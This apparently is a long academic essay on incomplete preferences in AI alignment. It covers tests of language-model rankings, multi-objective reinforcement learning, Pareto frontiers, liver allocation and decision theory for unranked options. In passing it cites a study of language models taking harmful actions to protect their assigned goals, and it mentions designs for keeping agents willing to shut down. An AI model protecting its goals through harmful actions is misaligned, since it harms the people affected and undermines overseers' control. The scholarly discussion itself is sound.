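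Several rankings inside a language model are not necessarily permissible orderings in Hájek and Rabinowicz's sense. DeepSeek-R1 14B's rankings in the car dilemmas could reflect several reasonable ways of weighing lives, which would explain why many of the dilemmas are hard for it. But the same model has about four rankings of isotopes by half-life, and half-lives are comparable. It also places Denver third among the 50 cities in two of its population rankings and 41st in its main one. Chawla and colleagues attribute the extra rankings to plural values in the moral task and to "structured confusion" in the factual ones. That may be right, but the statistics look the same in both kinds of task, so the distinction depends on what we already know about the subject.

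Fitting a single ranking doesn't prove that a model's values are well ordered either. OLMo 3 7B has a single ranking of half-lives, but Chawla and colleagues suggest that models with little knowledge of the subject produce one uninformative order. Gemma 4 31B fits one ranking on three of the four tasks and still fails the transitivity test on all of them, so something other than a mixture of rankings must explain those violations. Still, the mixture usually predicted choices on unseen pairs at least as well as a single ranking, with the largest gains on car dilemmas and half-lives. Chawla and colleagues acknowledge that correlated noise could look like several rankings, and that they have no independent evidence that the rankings exist inside the models.

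Language models often refused to choose in difficult ethical cases or stated that they were picking at random. Chawla and colleagues did not analyze these responses as evidence of gaps, though they are some of the most relevant evidence. They discarded answers that named neither option and added a coin toss to their statistical model to account for random picks. They also dropped the ratings in which human judges found neither joke funnier. These steps make sense for estimating rankings, but a refusal to choose may be the closest a model comes in this experiment to reporting that it has no preference.

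### Why the two sets of results can both be right

Chawla and colleagues present their results as a challenge to work that fits a single utility function, including that of Mazeika and colleagues. The two results conflict less than they seem to, partly because the teams tested different models. Mazeika and colleagues found the most coherence in the largest models of early 2025, while the seven models that Chawla and colleagues later tested have at most about 35 billion parameters.

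The two teams also make different assumptions about noise. Strong stochastic transitivity must hold if the same kind of noise affects every option, but it can fail in a model like that of Mazeika and colleagues, which lets each outcome have its own spread. Suppose B has a very wide spread and the two versions of A have narrow ones. The fitted model can then predict that people choose A+ over A 90% of the time, A+ over B about 52% of the time, and B over A about 52% of the time. These predictions almost exactly match the annotators' choices, so a good fit doesn't rule out incomparability. The fitted averages would still put B between A+ and A, so anyone who read only the averages would see a complete ranking.

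No spread can explain a cycle in majority choices, such as the one GPT-OSS 20B produced. It more often chose to sacrifice a male athlete than a male executive, and the executive than an old woman, but it strongly favoured sacrificing the old woman over the athlete. In the model of Mazeika and colleagues, the option with the higher average always wins more than half the time, so the majority choices can't form a cycle. A cycle isn't a sign of incomparability either, because someone who finds two options incomparable has no reason to favour one over the other, and GPT-OSS 20B strongly favoured one side in at least one of these comparisons. The transitivity test detects both cycles and incomparability but doesn't distinguish between them.

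Larger models have low rates of cycling, but their preferences could still have many gaps where two outcomes are incomparable. The small-improvement test for such gaps requires both an outcome and a slightly improved version of it, and triples drawn at random from 500 varied outcomes will rarely include such a pair.

### Conflicts between principles

*AI Alignment at Your Discretion* measures how often the principles that a model should follow conflict, using 21 principles and two datasets in which people compared pairs of answers for safety training. For each principle, GPT-4o judged which answer in a pair followed it better, or that neither did. At least two principles favoured different answers in 15% to 20% of the pairs. In the rest, either all the principles that favoured an answer favoured the same one, or no principle favoured either answer.

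This is a useful measure of how often the principles alone fail to decide, but it doesn't measure how often a choice is hard. For example, helpfulness and harmlessness conflict when a user requests bomb-making instructions, but refusing is still clearly better. Wang objects more generally that a conflict between principles shows only that each answer does better on some objective, which makes both Pareto-optimal but doesn't settle how they compare.

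The experiment also recorded how often annotators went against principles that agreed with each other. People did so in 29% of cases in one dataset and 14% in the other. The figures were 16% and 8% for DeepSeek-V3 (December 2024), and 9% and 7% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet (2024). GPT-4o did so in less than 1% of cases, but it had also supplied the judgements about each principle, so this mostly shows that it agreed with itself. These figures exclude cases where a model answered that it had no preference. The researchers then ranked the principles by giving each a single priority score, calculated like a chess rating.

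Newer tests are still mostly designed to find a ranking. *Probing the Structure and Dynamics of LLM Value Expression through Value Conflicts* (2026) builds 12 conflicts from the psychologist Shalom Schwartz's theory of basic values, which arranges ten values in a circle with opposing ones, such as power and universalism, on opposite sides. Using opposed values is a good way to reveal a model's priorities, but the options can still be easy to rank if one of them sacrifices a lot of one value for very little of the other.

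*Characterizing When Language Models Take Harmful Actions to Protect Their Assigned Goals* (2026) cites a study in which a model's priorities shifted when the researchers replaced multiple-choice questions with open-ended ones. It concludes from the wider literature that models have structured priorities, but that these vary with the elicitation method. A gap that appears in one format might therefore be absent in another.

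*Constitutional Value Potentials* (Che and Wu, 2026) gives each value, such as honesty or helpfulness, a direction in a model's internal activations, and uses the difference between two of these to read which value has priority in a conflict. Across five models, these readings scored between 0.69 and 0.81 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. They were less accurate when both values were protective. In Qwen 2.5 7B (2024), changing the activations along these directions also shifted the model's trade-offs as intended on all eight pairs tested. This is some evidence that the priorities are real features of the model. But the method reduces each conflict to a single margin, and a margin near zero could mean that the values are tied, that the model is uncertain, or that it has no ranking of them.

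### Whether choices can ever reveal incomparability

Wang argues that behaviour alone can't establish that a model finds two options incomparable. Economic studies of language models assume that the model either prefers one option or is indifferent. And since we define incomparability by reflecting on values, Wang thinks choices can't clearly distinguish it from equality or uncertainty. A model that chooses each option half the time might find them incomparable, find them equal, or be uncertain which is better. It might also have been trained to choose at random, which is part of one proposal for keeping agents willing to shut down.

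Wang also doubts that a language model asked about Lisbon and Barcelona is really choosing between them, since it predicts what a decision-maker would say and has no stake in the seafood or the cost of the trip. This is a good reason not to read too much into the word "preference", which Chawla and colleagues say they use only to mean that a model behaves as if it had one. But when a model books the trip, how it responds to unranked options matters whether or not it has a stake in them.

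The argument seems too strong about equality, because researchers can apply the small-improvement test to a model's repeated choices among three options: A, B, and A+, a slightly improved version of A. If the model reliably chooses A+ over A but chooses B half the time against either one, then A and B aren't equal in its preferences.

Position bias could complicate running this test on a language model. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* found that this bias appears when options are nearly identical, as A and A+ are by design. If a model always takes the first option, its answers will split evenly across the two orders, and the test will fail before B is introduced. The improvement therefore has to be large enough for the model to choose A+ over A in both orders, but too small to determine the choice between A+ and B. Gambles might work well, because the models in that study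 consistently chose one gamble over another when it was at least as good in every respect and better in one.

Wang's argument about uncertainty is stronger. A model that knows little about two isotopes might split evenly when asked which has the longer half-life, and do so again when one is replaced by a slightly longer-lived isotope. Its choices would pass the small-improvement test for incomparability even though one half-life is longer. We can look up half-lives, but we have no such reference for a choice between two pedestrians, and an epistemicist would say that the model, like the rest of us, doesn't know which choice is better.

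Asking the model directly would help only if its reports were reliable. Offering Claude Sonnet 4.5 a "not enough information" answer led it to report gaps that didn't exist, and offering an "incomparable" answer could do the same. A better experiment would combine the model's reports with the small-improvement test. It would offer separate answers for a tie, doubt and no ranking, and check whether the model answers "no ranking" for the same pairs that pass the test. It would then supply any missing facts and check whether the answer changes. None of the experiments described here did this, so it is still unclear whether current language models have gaps in their own preferences or only fill in gaps in other people's.

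## Keeping several objectives apart

Multi-objective reinforcement learning gives an agent a separate reward for each objective. The training algorithm looks for Pareto-optimal policies, and a further rule selects one of them. These methods might leave some options unranked, or they might only delay when someone ranks them.

Methods for keeping several objectives apart existed before anyone applied them to alignment. Vamplew, Dazeley and colleagues (2018), in *Human-aligned artificial intelligence is a multiobjective problem*, observed that ethical, legal and safety-based proposals for constraining AI all require an agent to consider several potentially conflicting factors. They argued that maximising the expected value of a single number handles such conflicts badly, and proposed a vector of utilities with a non-linear rule for choosing actions (one that does more than add up weighted scores).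 By 2024, the field was also presenting these methods as a way to serve people whose values conflict (Vamplew, *Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*).

### Vector rewards and the Pareto frontier

The managers of a reservoir with a hydroelectric plant want to generate power, supply farmers with water and avoid floods. Engineers would usually combine these aims into one reward, with a large penalty for a flood, a bonus for power and a smaller penalty whenever the farmers go short. They would train a system, watch what it does, adjust the numbers and try again until it behaves acceptably. Hayes, Rădulescu and colleagues (2021), in *A Practical Guide to Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning and Planning*, call this a "semi-blind manual process". The engineers see only the policies produced by the numbers they tried, so they may settle for an acceptable policy when a much better one exists.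 They also have to guess how much the government or the farmers care about each aim.

Hayes and colleagues compare two studies of a controller for a wet clutch, which should engage both quickly and smoothly. The earlier study used a single reward and got acceptable results. The later study tried several ways of combining the two aims, and some of its policies were better than the original ones. The comparison is good evidence for searching more widely, but a wider search over single rewards might have found some of the same policies.

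In the multi-objective version, each step produces a vector of rewards, with one number for each objective. The value of a policy is then a vector of the expected total of each reward, usually with later rewards counting for less. Unlike a single reward, which ranks all policies, these vectors give only a partial order, because one policy may generate more power while another causes fewer floods.

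The Pareto frontier is the set of all Pareto-optimal policies. If the only policies are A, B and C, with scores of (9, 3), (3, 9) and (5, 5), all three are on the frontier. An algorithm doesn't always have to find the whole frontier. If the designers know that the user's utility is a weighted sum, they need only the policies with the highest sum for some choice of weights, which here are A and B. Hayes and colleagues therefore recommend starting with what is known about the user's utility, then deciding whether the policy may act at random, and only then choosing which set of policies to look for.

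Hayes and colleagues criticise the older habit of always computing the full Pareto frontier, which is often too large to compute and may contain many policies the user would hate. The problem gets worse with more objectives, and they mention a study that lists 17 for the purchase of a single tank. If two tanks had independent random scores on two objectives, then half the time one tank would be at least as good as the other on both. With 17 objectives, this would happen about once in 65,000 comparisons, so almost every tank would be on the frontier.

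Separate scores can also reveal that an objective is missing. In another of their examples, a city trains a traffic controller with pollution as one objective, and a map shows that the proposed policies would leave the air around a school unusually dirty. The city can split pollution into two objectives, one for the whole area and one for sensitive places, and train again. Someone who saw only a total score would have had less reason to look at the map.

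### Rules for choosing among A, B and C

The frontier doesn't determine what the agent should do, so the agent needs a selection rule. In the table, x is an option's score on the first value and y is its score on the second.

| Rule | Procedure | Choice | What it assumes about the scales |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum | Maximise wx + (1 − w)y | A if w is above 0.5, B if it is below | A point of x is always worth the same amount of y |
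| Worst case | Maximise the lower of x and y | C | A score of 5 is equally good on either scale |
| Strict lexical priority | Maximise x, and use y only to break ties | A | No common unit, but any gain in x outweighs any loss in y |
| Floor | Discard options with y below 5, then maximise x | C | No common unit, but 5 is the right minimum for y |
| Constrained optimisation | Maximise some function of x and y within set limits | C, if the function is x + y and both scores must be at least 4 | Whatever the function and the limits assume |

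A weighted sum sets a fixed exchange rate between values. With w at 0.6, a point of the first value is worth 1.5 points of the second, however much of the second the agent already has. For the reason given earlier, no weight would lead the agent to choose C.

We can also read the weights as beliefs. Hayes and colleagues describe a result from the 1980s showing that a problem with several objectives and a weighted sum has the same mathematical form as a problem with one true objective that the agent can't observe. An agent with a weight of 0.6 on the first value acts like one that is 60% sure the first value is all that matters and 40% sure the second is. They add that such an agent could never learn which objective is the true one, because there isn't one. Someone who believes in a single unknown objective would disagree, but the result shows that both sides can use the same algorithm, at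 least if they accept weighted sums.

Bontempi (2025), in *Ethics2vec*, infers the weights from an agent's behaviour. He assumes that if a person accepts the behaviour, it is optimal for some weighted sum of the things she cares about. Suppose a self-driving car learned to drive in the Arizona desert, where collisions are unlikely. On this account, a driver who accepts the same driving style in the centre of Naples gives human life less weight than the car's designers intended.

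This may draw her attention to a risk she hadn't noticed, but it is a poor way to find out what she values. She may have had no better car to choose. If she accepted an agent that chose C over A and B, no weight would explain her choice, although preferring a compromise seems reasonable. Bontempi claims that alignment is possible only if human and artificial values share a space in which we can measure distances. The lexical and floor rules are counterexamples, since an agent can follow them without any measure that covers both values.

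The worst-case rule needs no exchange rate, but it has to compare scores on one value with scores on the other. If the designers marked the second value out of 20 instead of 10, its scores would double, making A, B and C (9, 6), (3, 18) and (5, 10). The lowest scores would then be 6, 3 and 5, so the rule would choose A instead of C. With a weighted sum, the designers could cancel the change by halving the weight on the second value, but the worst-case rule has no weights, so they must already know which scores on the two scales are equally good.

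This rule also gives an odd result on the small-improvement test. It ties A, A+ and B, because each has a lowest score of 3. Tying both A and A+ with B seems right for a hard choice, since a small improvement doesn't settle it, but A+ is plainly better than A. Breaking ties by the higher score would rank A+ above A, but it would also rank A+ above B, so a tiny improvement would again decide the choice.

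When a rule sets a floor for one value, the whole value judgement lies in the choice of floor. If the minimum for the second value is 3, the rule selects A. Raising it to 3.1 rules out A and selects C, which lowers the first score from 9 to 5. Any floor above 5 and up to 9 selects B. A floor therefore works best when a particular minimum has an independent reason behind it, such as the amount of water a town needs to drink. Nobody can say how much care for his mother would be the minimum for Sartre's student, so a floor on that value would be about as arbitrary as a weight.

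All of these rules produce a complete ranking of the options they allow, so none of them can leave A and B unranked. They differ in what a designer has to know to use them and in how much harm a wrong guess does.

### One decision or many

So far the agent has had to choose A, B or C outright. If it could instead toss a coin to choose between A and B, it would score 6 on each value on average. That beats C on both values, so C is no longer Pareto-optimal if we judge by average scores.

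Hayes and colleagues distinguish applying the rule to a policy's average scores from applying it to the result of each run and then averaging. The two methods can give different answers under the worst-case rule. Which one is appropriate depends on who bears the results.

| Policy | Lower of the two average scores | Average of the lower score in each run |
|---|---|---|
| Toss a coin between A and B | 6 | 3 |
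| Always choose C | 5 | 5 |

In their example, a commuter with a flexible employer can be late on some days as long as she is usually on time, so her average journey matters. If she has to pay a fine each time she is late, every journey matters. Sartre's student chooses only once, and a coin toss would let either France or his mother down badly. If he wanted to avoid that, he should judge each outcome separately and take the compromise. An adviser to thousands of students might care about the average too, although each student would still live with one outcome. A weighted sum of the objectives gives the same answer whether it is applied to the average outcome or to each outcome and then averaged.

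Randomising can be unacceptable even when the average results are good. Hayes and colleagues point out that patients would object to a random choice of medicine, and that a policy with some chance of draining a whole reservoir onto a town is unacceptable whatever its other results.

Judging each run separately is harder to implement. Standard reinforcement learning works out the best action from the present situation and the rewards still to come. With a non-linear rule, the best action can also depend on the rewards the agent has already collected. For example, an agent meant to raise its lower score has to track which score is currently lower. Hayes and colleagues say that this rules out many standard methods and that researchers have studied the problem too little.

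Randomising also shows that a constraint implies an exchange rate between the two values. Suppose the second score must average at least 5. The best policy is to choose A two thirds of the time and B one third, which averages 7 on the first score and 5 on the second. Raising the minimum to 6 would require an even split and lower the first average to 6. The agent therefore gives up one point of the first value for one point of the second, just as if the designer had set w to 0.5. This rate comes from the scores of the available options rather than from the designer, so the same minimum could produce a different rate with different options.

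Designers often enforce a constraint by subtracting a penalty from the reward whenever the agent falls short. This can work if the penalty is proportional to the shortfall and the agent must choose a single option. If the designers instead add a fixed bonus for every point of the second value, the reward is again a weighted sum, and the agent won't choose C however large the bonus is.

### Strict priority and very small gains

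Strict lexical priority is attractive when one objective, such as not killing anyone, seems too important to trade against others. It also spares designers from setting an exchange rate between objectives. But the agent will sacrifice everything on the lower objective for even the smallest gain on the higher one.

Suppose a new option, D, scores 9.001 on the first value and 0 on the second. The agent will choose it over A, which scores 9 and 3, giving up 3 points on the second value to gain a thousandth of a point on the first. A weighted sum would favour D only if the first value's weight were more than 3,000 times the second's. If D's advantage were a millionth of a point, the ratio would have to be above 3 million. No finite weight can match strict priority for every possible gain, which is why Benavoli and colleagues describe strict priority as one scale of value being infinitely larger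 than another.

In practice, the lower objective may hardly ever count. The agent consults it only when options tie exactly on the higher one, and two estimates of something like risk or profit will almost never be equal. An agent with strict priority for the first value then behaves much like one that was never given the second value. Uncertainty makes this worse. If preventing deaths has strict priority and nearly every action has some tiny effect on the chance of a death, the agent will choose all its actions by those effects.

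One remedy is to ignore small differences on the higher-priority objective, but this can make the agent's preferences cyclic. Suppose the agent treats first scores within 0.5 of each other as tied, and its options are X at (9, 3), Y at (8.6, 4) and Z at (8.2, 5). It prefers Y to X and Z to Y, because in each pair the first scores count as tied and the preferred option has the higher second score. But it also prefers X to Z, because X's first score is 0.8 higher.

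Another remedy is to treat the higher objective as satisfied once it reaches some level. If 5 is enough on the first value, A and C meet that level but B doesn't, so the agent chooses C for its better second score. This avoids the circle because the agent compares each option's first score with a fixed level rather than with the other options' first scores. The level is also a floor with the values swapped, so designers again need a reason for choosing it.

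Strict priority therefore seems better suited to requirements that an agent can fully meet than to quantities it can always increase. Benavoli and colleagues suggest that an AI system could give its system prompt, which contains the developer's standing instructions, strict priority over users' requests. That makes sense for an instruction never to reveal a password, but a system told to keep answers as short as possible would save a few words by leaving out a warning the user needed. Benavoli and colleagues mainly want strict priority for shutdown instructions, which an agent either obeys or doesn't.

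### How analysts used a frontier for donated livers

Liver distribution policy in the United States determines how far a donated organ may travel. Offering livers over a wider area gives the sickest patients a better chance of a transplant wherever they live, but it also means longer journeys, higher costs and more risk of damage to the organ. In *Balancing Efficiency and Fairness in Liver Distribution*, Bertsimas, Papalexopoulos and colleagues simulated many possible policies using patient and organ records from 2010 and 2011, and averaged each policy's results over 20 runs.

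They compared seven types of policy. Some divide the country into districts, and others draw circles around the donor's hospital and offer the liver to patients in the inner circle before those in the outer one. Continuous scoring is the simplest to describe.

1. The most urgent patients within 600 nautical miles get the first offers, nearest first, with extra points for a matching blood type.
2. Everyone else in the country then receives a score equal to their medical urgency minus λ times their distance from the donor's hospital.
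3. The patient with the highest score gets the next offer, and time on the waiting list at that level of urgency breaks ties.

This policy combines several of the rules above. The most urgent patients have lexical priority within a fixed distance, a weighted sum ranks everyone else, and waiting time counts only when scores are equal. The parameter λ is the exchange rate between urgency and distance. Suppose one patient has an urgency score of 30 and is 500 miles away, while another has a score of 25 and is 50 miles away. If λ is 0.01, their totals are 25 and 24.5, so the sicker patient gets the offer. If λ is 0.02, the totals are 20 and 24, and the nearer patient gets it. If λ is 0, only urgency counts, as in the policy of sharing livers nationally.

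For each policy, Bertsimas and colleagues recorded deaths, transport distance and time, the share of livers that had to be flown, and how much access varied between regions. Wang reports that they plotted the results as trade-off curves, showing which policies were worse than some other policy on every measure and which were on the frontier. They left the choice among the frontier policies to transplant policymakers.

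This division of labour was sensible because analysts can work out how many deaths a given λ would lead to, but their expertise doesn't equip them to judge how many deaths a fairer distribution is worth. Wang notes that each policy on the frontier is a complete rule, so once policymakers adopt one, a computer ranks the patients for every liver. It will rank even two patients who might be impossible to rank on the merits. The frontier is still an improvement on a λ that engineers picked for convenience, because it moves the hard choice from individual patients to policies and lets people see what they are trading.

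Keeping objectives apart can also show that some improvements require no trade-off. In simulations, Bertsimas and colleagues found that ranking patients by a more accurate prediction of who would die soon, without changing the districts, prevented an average of 418 deaths a year. This improvement came from better information about patients and did not require anyone to weigh fairness against saving lives.

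Akshat, Gentry and Raghavan (2022), in *Heterogeneous donor circles for fair liver transplant allocation*, apply a worst-case rule to liver policy, drawing donation areas to maximise the lowest ratio of organ supply to patient demand at any transplant centre. The rule is easier to justify here than in the student's case, because every centre's score is a ratio of livers to patients and a designer can compare the scores directly, whereas service to France and care for a mother have no common measure. The University of Maryland's *New model for U.S. liver transplant allocation could reduce disparities, save lives* (2020) describes simulations of a design that improves the worst ratio. The variance between areas in how sick patients were when they received a liver fell from 7.26 to 1.61, and the design could save an average of 340 lives over four years. If these results hold outside the simulation,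 fairness and saving lives conflicted less than the old policy made it seem.

Some proposals keep objectives apart by treating some of them as constraints. *A harm-threshold model for ethical organ allocation* (Lin, 2025) proposes a rule that maximises the expected benefit after a transplant, within two limits. The rule acts on a predicted difference between patients only if the prediction is reliable enough, and it may not pass over someone at high risk of dying soon for a marginal or uncertain gain. Lin tested how the results changed with different limits. This matters because the limits now determine the trade-off between urgency and benefit. *Ethics of allocation of donor organs* describes a priority rule from the medical ethicist Robert Veatch, who would rank duties such as treating patients equally above good consequences. Policymakers could then pursue the best results among the policies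 that treat patients equally. A policy can fully meet this requirement, so giving it priority is less likely to prevent other goals from influencing the choice.

### Language models with more than one objective

Developers also train language models for several objectives, such as helpfulness, accuracy and harmlessness. Wang discusses DeepSeek-R1, whose developers balanced performance against certain alignment goals, and Constitutional AI, which trains a model to follow a list of written principles. Wang argues that in both cases the developers settle the trade-offs during training, using reward models that still produce a single number. The finished model may discuss conflicting values fluently, even though it was trained as if every conflict had already been resolved.

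Some methods keep the objectives separate for longer. Wang cites Agnihotri and colleagues' *Multi-Objective Preference Optimization* (2025) as an example of a Pareto method for alignment. These methods generally produce a range of models with different trade-offs, so that someone can choose among them later.

Suppose A, B and C from the numerical example are three answers to a prompt, each scored on two objectives, and that the original model was equally likely to give any of them. The developer trains three versions of the model, with a different weighting of the objectives for each. The earlier formula gives how reward changes an answer's probability, with the penalty strength β set to 1.

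| Weight on the first objective | Gives A | Gives B | Gives C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 20% | 67% | 13% |
| 0.5 | 42% | 42% | 16% |
| 0.6 | 67% | 20% | 13% |

Each version has its own complete ranking. The middle version gives A and B equally often because their rewards are equal. If A+ replaced A, it would give A+ 48% of the time and B 38%. A user who is offered all three versions has more control than one who gets only the middle version, because she can choose the weighting when she uses the model instead of having it set during training. But the version she chooses applies the same weighting to every answer it writes.

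A developer could instead maximise helpfulness while keeping harmlessness above a minimum. This would rule out dangerous answers that a weighted sum might allow because they are very helpful. But it would rank the remaining answers by helpfulness alone, so a slightly more helpful answer would rank above a much safer one.

Together, the versions contain information that none of them has alone. A is the most likely answer at one end of the range of weights and B at the other, while C is the least likely in every version. Comparing the versions shows that the order of A and B depends on the weight. To use this information, the system would have to keep all three versions running, or at least save their scores, instead of asking the user to pick one and discarding the rest.

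### Wang's argument about frontiers

Since a Pareto frontier contains options with no agreed order, it may seem to be a list of hard choices. Wang argues that it isn't, because two options on the frontier can stand in any of these relations:

- **One may be clearly better.** Preventing the Holocaust and having a piece of cake are both Pareto-optimal if one objective is saving lives and another is eating cake. Nobody finds that choice hard.
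- **They may be equal.** A shopper might be indifferent between three apples with four oranges and one apple with seven oranges. Neither bundle has more of both fruits, so both can be on the frontier.
- **They may be incomparable.** Another shopper might have no preference between the same two bundles and still have none after a small improvement to one of them. The bundles would be on the frontier for her too.

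This is because Pareto optimality depends only on how the options rank on each objective, and contains no information about how the objectives compare. The same is true of A, B and C.

| Permissible weights on the first value | How A and B compare | Pareto-optimal options |
|---|---|---|
| Only 0.5 | Equal | A, B and C |
| Only 0.6 | A is better | A, B and C |
| Any from 0.4 to 0.6 | Incomparable | A, B and C |

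The argument is sound, and it implies that a system would ask for human input far too often if it did so whenever two options were both on the Pareto frontier, especially with many objectives. For example, it would ask a person whether to save a life if doing so meant losing a slice of cake.

Wang accepts that a frontier isn't meant to determine which option to choose, and that people mostly use it to discard bad options. But Wang also claims that no later step in multi-objective optimisation can identify incomparable options. This is true if the later step uses a single weighted sum or any of the other rules described above, since each of them ranks all the options it is given.

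The claim seems too strong if it covers every possible method. Hayes and colleagues start with a set of utility functions and keep each policy that is best under at least one of them. If the set contains every weighted sum with w from 0.4 to 0.6, A and B stay and C drops out. The list of kept policies alone doesn't distinguish a hard choice from a tie, because A and B would also both stay if 0.5 were the only weight. But a system that also kept the totals at each weight could distinguish them by checking whether the order changes with the weight. Wang's proposed remedy relies on much the same information.

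The mathematics doesn't determine the range of permissible weights. Someone has to decide that 0.4 is permissible and 0.2 is not, and if the range is too wide, easy choices would count as hard, which is the cake problem again.

Hayes and colleagues also interpret the set differently, usually as representing uncertainty about what a user wants. In one of their scenarios, the user's utility function becomes known after training, and the system applies it to the policies it has learned. In another, the user looks at the policies and chooses one, so her utility function stays implicit in her decision. Both scenarios assume that a ranking exists, either in a formula or in her head. That assumption is reasonable when the weights are market prices, as in one of their examples, but less so for the student.

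If the user has no ranking, the problem with forced choices can return when she selects a policy. For large sets of policies, Hayes and colleagues describe a method that fits a model of the user's utility to her comparisons of pairs. If she finds A and B incomparable, and picks A now and B a month later, a system built to follow changing preferences will treat this as a shift in her priorities and switch policies.

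## How an agent with incomplete preferences can choose, and whether it can be exploited

An agent that leaves two options unranked must still act when offered both. Critics doubt that such an agent can choose sensibly over time, because a series of harmless-looking choices might leave it with something worse than it started with. If they are right, we should expect capable AI systems to end up with complete preferences, whatever their designers intended.

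### Sets of utility functions

A single utility function can't represent a gap in an agent's preferences, but a set of utility functions can. In a multi-utility representation, the agent ranks X at least as high as Y exactly when every function in the set gives X at least as much expected utility as Y. The numerical example has this form, with one utility function for each permissible weight from 0.4 to 0.6. An ensemble of separately trained reward models could also have this form.

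Aumann's 1962 theory used a single function that gave the better of two ranked lotteries the higher number. But the function also gave numbers to unranked lotteries, so nobody could tell from the numbers alone which pairs were unranked. Dubra, Maccheroni and Ok solved this problem in 2004 by proving that, under mild technical conditions, preferences over lotteries have a multi-utility representation if and only if they satisfy transitivity, independence and a version of continuity that doesn't presuppose completeness. An agent can therefore give up completeness and keep nearly everything else in the utility theorem.

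Nau (2006), in *The Shape of Incomplete Preferences*, drops completeness from a theory that covers an agent's beliefs as well as its values. The result is a convex set of expected utilities, so any mixture of two members is also in the set. The unbroken range of weights from 0.4 to 0.6, for example, is convex.

### Two rules for choosing

If one option is best under every function in the set, the agent should take it. Otherwise it needs a rule. One natural candidate, maximality, allows any option that no single alternative beats at every permissible weight. Another, often called E-admissibility, allows only options that are best at some permissible weight.

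The rules disagree about some compromises. Let D now be an option that scores 5.9 on each value.

| Weight on the first value | Total for A | Total for B | Total for D |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 5.4 | 6.6 | 5.9 |
| 0.5 | 6 | 6 | 5.9 |
| 0.6 | 6.6 | 5.4 | 5.9 |

D beats A at one end of the range and B at the other, so neither A nor B beats D at every weight, and maximality allows D. But at every weight either A or B scores at least 6, so D is never best and E-admissibility rules it out.

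Which rule is right depends partly on why A and B are incomparable. On the vagueness view, each way of making "better" precise ranks some available option above D, so D is definitely not the best choice, even though no particular option is definitely better than it. Someone who thinks that A, B and D simply don't compare has less reason to reject D, because it meets Sen's standard, which requires only that no available option is better.

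E-admissibility also requires more information than the agent's preferences between pairs. Suppose another compromise scores 6.2 on each value. It is best at a weight of 0.5, so it is allowed if every weight from 0.4 to 0.6 is permissible, but not if only 0.4 and 0.6 are. The agent has the same preferences between pairs in both cases, because an option that beats another at 0.4 and 0.6 also beats it at every weight in between. A developer who had learned only those preferences couldn't tell whether to allow the compromise.

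The dispute goes away if the agent can toss a coin and judges the toss by its average result. A toss between A and B is worth 6 at every weight, which beats D. More generally, if an agent can randomise freely over a finite list of options, every option that is never best is worse than some mixture.

### A bonus in one of two envelopes

The best-known puzzle about incomplete preferences also involves a coin toss. In *Take the sugar*, Hare (2010) considers someone whose preferences fit the small-improvement test. He can't rank prize A against prize B, and slightly improving either one doesn't make him prefer it. The puzzle is what he should choose when one of two prospects comes with a small bonus and he doesn't know which prize each will bring.

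*Stochastic Dominance for Incomplete Preferences* (Francis and Gustafsson, 2025) gives a version with two careers and a one-dollar raise. We can picture each prospect as a sealed envelope whose contents were decided by a fair coin toss.

| Envelope | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | Lawyer | Poet |
| Sweetened | Poet, plus $1 | Lawyer, plus $1 |

The argument for taking the sweetened envelope is that both envelopes offer an even chance of each career, and the sweetened one adds a dollar either way. This argument uses stochastic dominance, the principle that an agent should prefer a gamble that gives it the same chances of better outcomes. A multi-utility representation also favors the sweetened envelope. Suppose the plain envelope is equally likely to contain A or B, and the sweetened one is equally likely to contain A+ or a version of B with half a point more on the second value.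 At every weight, the plain envelope is worth 6 on average and the sweetened one is worth 6.25.

The argument that the agent doesn't have to take the bonus starts from the fact that the coin has already landed. If it landed heads, the choice is between law and poetry plus a dollar, and the agent has no preference. If it landed tails, the agent has no preference either. The agent therefore knows that it would have no preference if it looked inside, and it seems strange that not looking should give it one. Bales, Cohen and Handfield, in *Decision theory for agents with incomplete preferences*, defend a criterion called Competitiveness, which allows the agent to take the bonus but doesn't require it.

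Francis and Gustafsson reply that people can't always adopt the attitudes they know they would have with full information. Suppose both envelopes contain the same prize, but one has an extra dollar if a coin lands heads and the other has it if the coin lands tails. The agent knows that it won't be indifferent once it sees the coin, but it should be indifferent now. Someone who thinks the agent should defer to its informed self about a lack of preference, but not about a lack of indifference, needs to explain why.

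A defender might answer that only final outcomes matter, and that the sweetened envelope never leads to a career the agent prefers. Francis and Gustafsson think this overlooks the reasons behind the agent's preferences. Poetry is more fulfilling and law pays better. Fulfilment favours one envelope on heads and the other equally strongly on tails, so it cancels out. The careers' difference in pay cancels out in the same way, so the only remaining reason to choose between the envelopes is the extra dollar, which favours the sweetened one.

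They also offer a positive argument, in which the agent can't compare an apple with an orange but prefers either to poison. In the table, the three states are equally likely.

| Gamble | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Apple | Orange | Poison |
| 2 | Poison | Orange | Apple |
| 3 | Orange | Poison | Apple |
| 4 | Orange | Apple | Poison |

1. Each gamble differs from the one before only by swapping poison with a fruit between two equally likely states. Since the agent can easily compare poison with either fruit, it should be indifferent to each swap.
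2. By transitivity, it should be indifferent between gambles 1 and 4.
3. Those two gambles have the same result in state 3. The sure-thing principle says to ignore states in which two gambles have the same result, so the agent should be indifferent to which of states 1 and 2 brings the apple and which brings the orange.
4. By the same reasoning, it should be indifferent between the plain envelope and a reversed one that contains poetry on heads and law on tails.
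5. The sweetened envelope is better than the reversed one by a dollar on either side of the coin, so it is better than the plain one too.

This is a strong argument, although an opponent could reject the sure-thing principle, which plays much the same role as independence does in the utility theorem. The philosopher Harvey Lederman proves that, when preferences are incomplete, independence conflicts with Negative Dominance, the principle that a gamble can be better than another only if one of its outcomes is better than one of the other's. Tossing a coin between A and B violates Negative Dominance, because the toss is better than D although neither A nor B is. Lederman also develops a consistent theory that keeps Negative Dominance and gives up independence.

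Francis and Gustafsson would give up Negative Dominance. They imagine a choice between a job that pays $160,000 with 35 days of holiday and an even gamble between a job that pays $100,000 with 55 days and one that pays $200,000 with 5 days. The first job offers more money and more holiday than the gamble does on average, so an employee might reasonably prefer it to the gamble, even if she couldn't rank it against either of the gamble's possible outcomes. This seems right, and it suggests that an agent with incomplete preferences should generally take the bonus.

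### Losing through two acceptable trades

In *Prospectism and the weak money pump argument*, Peterson (2015) replies to Hare with a different kind of objection, based on a series of choices. It applies to any agent that picks freely between unranked options, however that agent chooses in the envelope case.

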